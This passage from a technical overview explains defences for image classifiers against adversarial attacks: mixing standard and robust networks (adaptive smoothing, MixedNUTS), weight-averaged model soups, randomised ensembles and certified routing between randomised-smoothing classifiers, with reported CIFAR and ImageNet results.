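The margin has to exceed 0.67 when α = 0.6, but only 0.11 when α = 0.9. If α is 1/2 or less, the required margin is at least 1, which no network can exceed. Because the standard network might give a wrong class a probability of 1, the condition can't be weakened without an assumption about that network.

Here are two pictures of a cat with α = 0.6. The probabilities are for "cat" and "dog", and other classes share the rest.

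| Picture | Standard network, cat / dog | Robust network, cat / dog | Mixture, cat / dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.37 |
| Attacked | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.46 |

The robust network mislabels the original picture as "dog", but its lead for that label is only 0.30, so the mixture gives the standard network's answer. On the attacked picture, the robust network's margin for the correct label is 0.75, which is above 0.67, so the mixture is still correct even though the standard network is almost certain of "dog". If the robust network had instead given 0.70 to the correct label and 0.20 to "dog", its margin would have been only 0.50 and the mixture would have answered "dog".

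Mixing the networks' raw scores would not give this protection, because raw scores have no upper limit. If an attack put "dog" ahead by 30 in the standard network's scores, and "cat" led by 4 in the robust network's, the weighted sum would favour "dog" by 9.6. In experiments with several pairs of networks, Bai and colleagues also found that mixing probabilities balanced accuracy and robustness better than mixing scores.

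### Less confident when wrong

The example works because the robust network is less confident in its mistake on the unmodified picture than in its correct answer under attack. Bai and colleagues measured how far the predicted class leads the runner-up, using two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

| Average margin | Standard network | Robust network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, unmodified images | 0.982 | 0.854 |
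| Wrong, unmodified images | 0.698 | 0.434 |
| Right, under AutoAttack | none right | 0.774 |
| Wrong, under AutoAttack | 0.986 | 0.553 |

The robust network's confidence margin averages 0.774 when it is right under attack and 0.434 when it is wrong on unmodified images. The medians are further apart, at about 0.93 and 0.38. If the mixture requires a margin between the two averages before accepting the robust network's answer, it keeps most of that network's correct answers under attack and lets the standard network correct many of its mistakes. The standard network, by contrast, is slightly more confident in its mistakes under attack than in its correct answers on unmodified images. The margins under attack are upper estimates, because a stronger attack might shrink them.

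Mixing can recover accuracy only if the robust classifier's confidence is related to whether it is right. The construction with one strong feature and ten thousand weak ones lacks this property. The sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time whatever its value, so a rule that uses only x₁ has a margin of 0.90 whether it is right or wrong. If the averaging rule's answer counts as certain, then whenever the two rules disagree, the mixture either always follows x₁ or never does.

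Even a fixed weight gives a useful gain on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10s trained with TRADES, one with β = 0 (ordinary training) and one with β = 6. The mixture could reach about 92.5% standard accuracy and 50% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, whereas the β = 6 network alone has 84.9% and about 57%. The mixture was also clearly better than networks trained with intermediate β.

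### A weight that depends on the image

The best weighting of the two networks varies from image to image. The standard network does better on unmodified images, and the robust network does better when an attack targets the standard one. But the standard network also does better when an attack targets only the robust one, because the two have different weaknesses.

Bai and colleagues therefore train a third network to choose α for each image, and call the result adaptive smoothing. This mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes internal features from the other two networks as input. Those two networks stay fixed while the mixing network trains on unmodified and attacked images, including images from attacks designed to lower α.

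They prove that some choice of weights makes the mixture right whenever either network is right, provided no point lies within the perturbation budget of two images with different labels. But in the proof they set α by checking whether the standard network has the correct label, which a real system can't do. Under nearly the same condition, the theorem by Yang and colleagues already guarantees that a perfect classifier exists, though neither result shows that training can find one.

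The mixing network also gives attackers a new target. Its design comes from a 2017 detector of adversarial images, which other researchers defeated by attacking the detector and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues limit the possible damage by keeping α between 0.96 and 1 in their best CIFAR-10 model. Even if an attacker forces α down to 0.96, the robust network's answer is preserved when its rescaled probabilities have a margin of at least 0.042.

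That model has 95.23% standard accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for its robust network alone. Out of 10,000 test images, the mixture correctly classifies 198 more than the robust network without an attack and 263 fewer under attack.

*Divided We Fall* (2025) also blends several networks with a learned gate and reports higher standard and robust accuracy than defences that use a single network.

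### MixedNUTS: reshaping the confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do without the mixing network and instead exaggerate the difference between the robust network's confident and doubtful answers. They also replace the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest. The mixture then follows the robust network only if that network's lead over the standard network's choice exceeds (1 − α)/α. The reshaping has four steps:

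1. Rescale the robust network's raw scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add a constant c, then flatten negative values to nearly zero.
3. Raise the results to a power p, keeping their signs, and multiply by s.
4. Convert these numbers into probabilities and mix them with the standard network's answer.

For CIFAR-10, the chosen values are c = −1.1, p = 4 and s = 5. A top score of 2.5 becomes about 13.7, which gives that class nearly all the probability. A top score of 1.5 becomes about 0.02, which leaves each of the ten classes with a probability of roughly 10%. The class with the top score hardly ever changes, so the robust network's own accuracy stays almost the same.

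The researchers choose c, p and s by trying 512 combinations on 1,000 images. For each combination, they set α so that the margin condition holds for a fixed share of the attacked images that the robust network classifies correctly. This share is 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 99% on ImageNet. Attacking the robust network takes one to three hours on one graphics processor, and the search then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

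The table gives standard and robust accuracy. All the standard networks have a robust accuracy of 0%.

| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | not reported | 81.48% / 58.50% |

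MixedNUTS closes 49% of the gap in standard accuracy between the robust and standard networks on CIFAR-100, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. For each point of robust accuracy it loses, it gains 9 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing uses the same two networks but gains only 2.5 points per point lost. On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing starts from a slightly less robust network than MixedNUTS does, which explains part of its lower robust accuracy.

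A single network has since surpassed both mixtures in standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2025 vision transformer reaches 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy. A mixture could use that transformer as its robust half, but the gain might be smaller because there is less standard accuracy to recover.

### Did the attacks target the whole mixture?

Attacking only one of the two networks would be a poor test. MixedNUTS can also make weak attacks look unsuccessful because it counts the standard network's answer as 1 or 0. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't affect that value, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues therefore compute gradients on a smooth substitute, which uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and gives most of the robust network's share to its outputs before reshaping. They then test the resulting images on the real mixture.

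This mattered on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy appeared to be 42.97% when the attack followed gradients only through the reshaped outputs. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks had missed. With the better substitute, robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack found no additional vulnerable images. A second way of supplying gradients gave slightly higher robust accuracy on all three datasets.

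If the margin condition held for exactly the intended share of images, robust accuracy would be at least 70.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.0% on ImageNet. The measured figures are 0.2 to 0.5 points lower, so attacks on the whole mixture succeeded on only slightly more images than the researchers had allowed for.

The evidence for adaptive smoothing's best result is weaker. AutoAttack had access to gradients through the entire mixture, including the mixing network, but Bai and colleagues report a second attack, which also tries to lower α, only for smaller models. On CIFAR-10, the second attack lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 42.78% to 42.66%, but the robust network in that mixture has 53.09% robust accuracy by itself. The mixture therefore lost 10.4 points of robust accuracy and gained 6.6 points of standard accuracy, a much worse tradeoff than in the larger model.

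The same experiments show how much a mixing network depends on the attacks used to train it. A network trained against PGD gave the mixture 57.09% accuracy under PGD but only 40.02% under AutoAttack.

### What two networks cost

MixedNUTS runs both networks on every image. The paper reports extra computation "as low as 24.79%" on CIFAR-10, where the robust network is unusually compute-intensive. The increase is 39% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 mixture has 500 million parameters, compared with 267 million for its robust network.

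A fair comparison would give a single robust network the same resources as the mixture. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network to match a MixedNUTS mixture in size and computation, and it did no better than the smaller one. They think the original training schedule probably didn't suit the larger network, so a well-trained single network might still match the mixture.

### Averaging the weights instead

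Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoid the cost of a second network by averaging the networks' weights. They start with a robust network and briefly fine-tune copies of it for other goals, one of which is ordinary accuracy. If θ_rob and θ_std are the weights of the robust original and the copy with ordinary training, the "soup" is a network with weights

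w θ_rob + (1 − w) θ_std.

On ImageNet, changing w moved a vision transformer gradually between higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy, with no further training. But averaging makes sense only if corresponding weights have similar functions in both networks, which is why both copies come from the same original network. Unlike a soup, a mixture of outputs can use the most accurate standard network available, whatever its design.

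Croce and colleagues don't compare these soups with networks trained directly for the same balance of standard and robust accuracy, but they do compare soups with directly trained networks for robustness to several kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. The best soup classified 42.0% of images correctly under all of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all three. Soups make the balance between standard and robust accuracy easy to adjust, but there is little evidence that they improve it.

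### Choosing a network at random

A randomised ensemble picks one of its networks at random for each prediction, so the attacker doesn't know which one to fool. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. It reports 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of PGD adapted to the ensemble, compared with 42% for the baseline.

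These figures depend on the attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proposes a minimum standard for attacks. When every network labels an image correctly, the attack must find a perturbation that lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy if one exists. PGD isn't guaranteed to do this for neural networks, so the true figure may be lower than 55%.

Randomized ensembles can also reduce robust error only so far. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), if the individual networks have robust errors η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ …, the ensemble's robust error is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, and at most the robust error of the worst network. Two networks with robust errors of 50% could therefore reach 25% at best, and only if no single perturbation fooled both.

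A standard and a robust network are a bad pair by this measure. The two CIFAR-10 networks in MixedNUTS have robust errors of 100% and 28.93%. A random choice between them has a robust error of at least 28.93%, the smaller of that figure and half of 100%, so it can never be more robust than the robust network alone. Choosing each network half the time would give a standard accuracy of about 95.9% but a robust accuracy of at most 50%, because an attacker can always fool the standard network. MixedNUTS has a similar standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy because it uses the robust network's confidence to decide which answer to follow.

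### Routing between certified classifiers

If the robust network has a provable margin, the mixture is provably robust too. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), the conference version of the work on adaptive smoothing, derives certified radii in this way without assuming anything about the standard network. Mixing has worked less well with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. In a comparison at equal standard accuracy, using the tightest available proofs, a smoothed classifier alone certified more images than a mixture. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed classifiers often make correct predictions with margins too small for mixing.

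Smoothing trades accuracy for a larger certified radius as the standard deviation σ of the noise grows. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and 1.28 for σ = 1. But heavier noise hides more of the image, so p and accuracy both tend to fall.

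Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. This could invalidate the proof. As *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out, the guarantee assumes the same noise for the original image and the perturbed one, and an attacker's change might alter the choice. Sun and colleagues solve this with two stages:

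1. A router, which is itself a smoothed classifier, picks σ from a short list. Its certificate gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the choice.
2. A classifier smoothed with that σ labels the image and gets a radius of its own.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two. The allowed chance of a false certificate, 0.1% in total, is split equally between the stages.

The router can also send different images to different expert networks. Mueller and colleagues had earlier built a certified router that chose between a standard network and a robust one, according to Sun and colleagues.

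The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size. Only the network behind the router had extra fine-tuning.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
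| Chosen by the router | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The router beats the heaviest noise at every radius shown, by more than 22 points at radius 0. But a fixed σ of 0.5 is 2 to 4 points better than the router at every radius up to 1.25, and fails only at 1.75. So routing extends the range of radii but loses a few points at the smaller ones. On ImageNet, where the router chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, its standard accuracy is 0.4 points lower than that of a fixed σ of 0.5. At a radius of 2, it certifies 17.0% of images, compared with none for σ = 0.5 and 24.0% for σ = 1.

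Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds with the router and 14.1 seconds without it, using 10,000 noisy copies at each stage.
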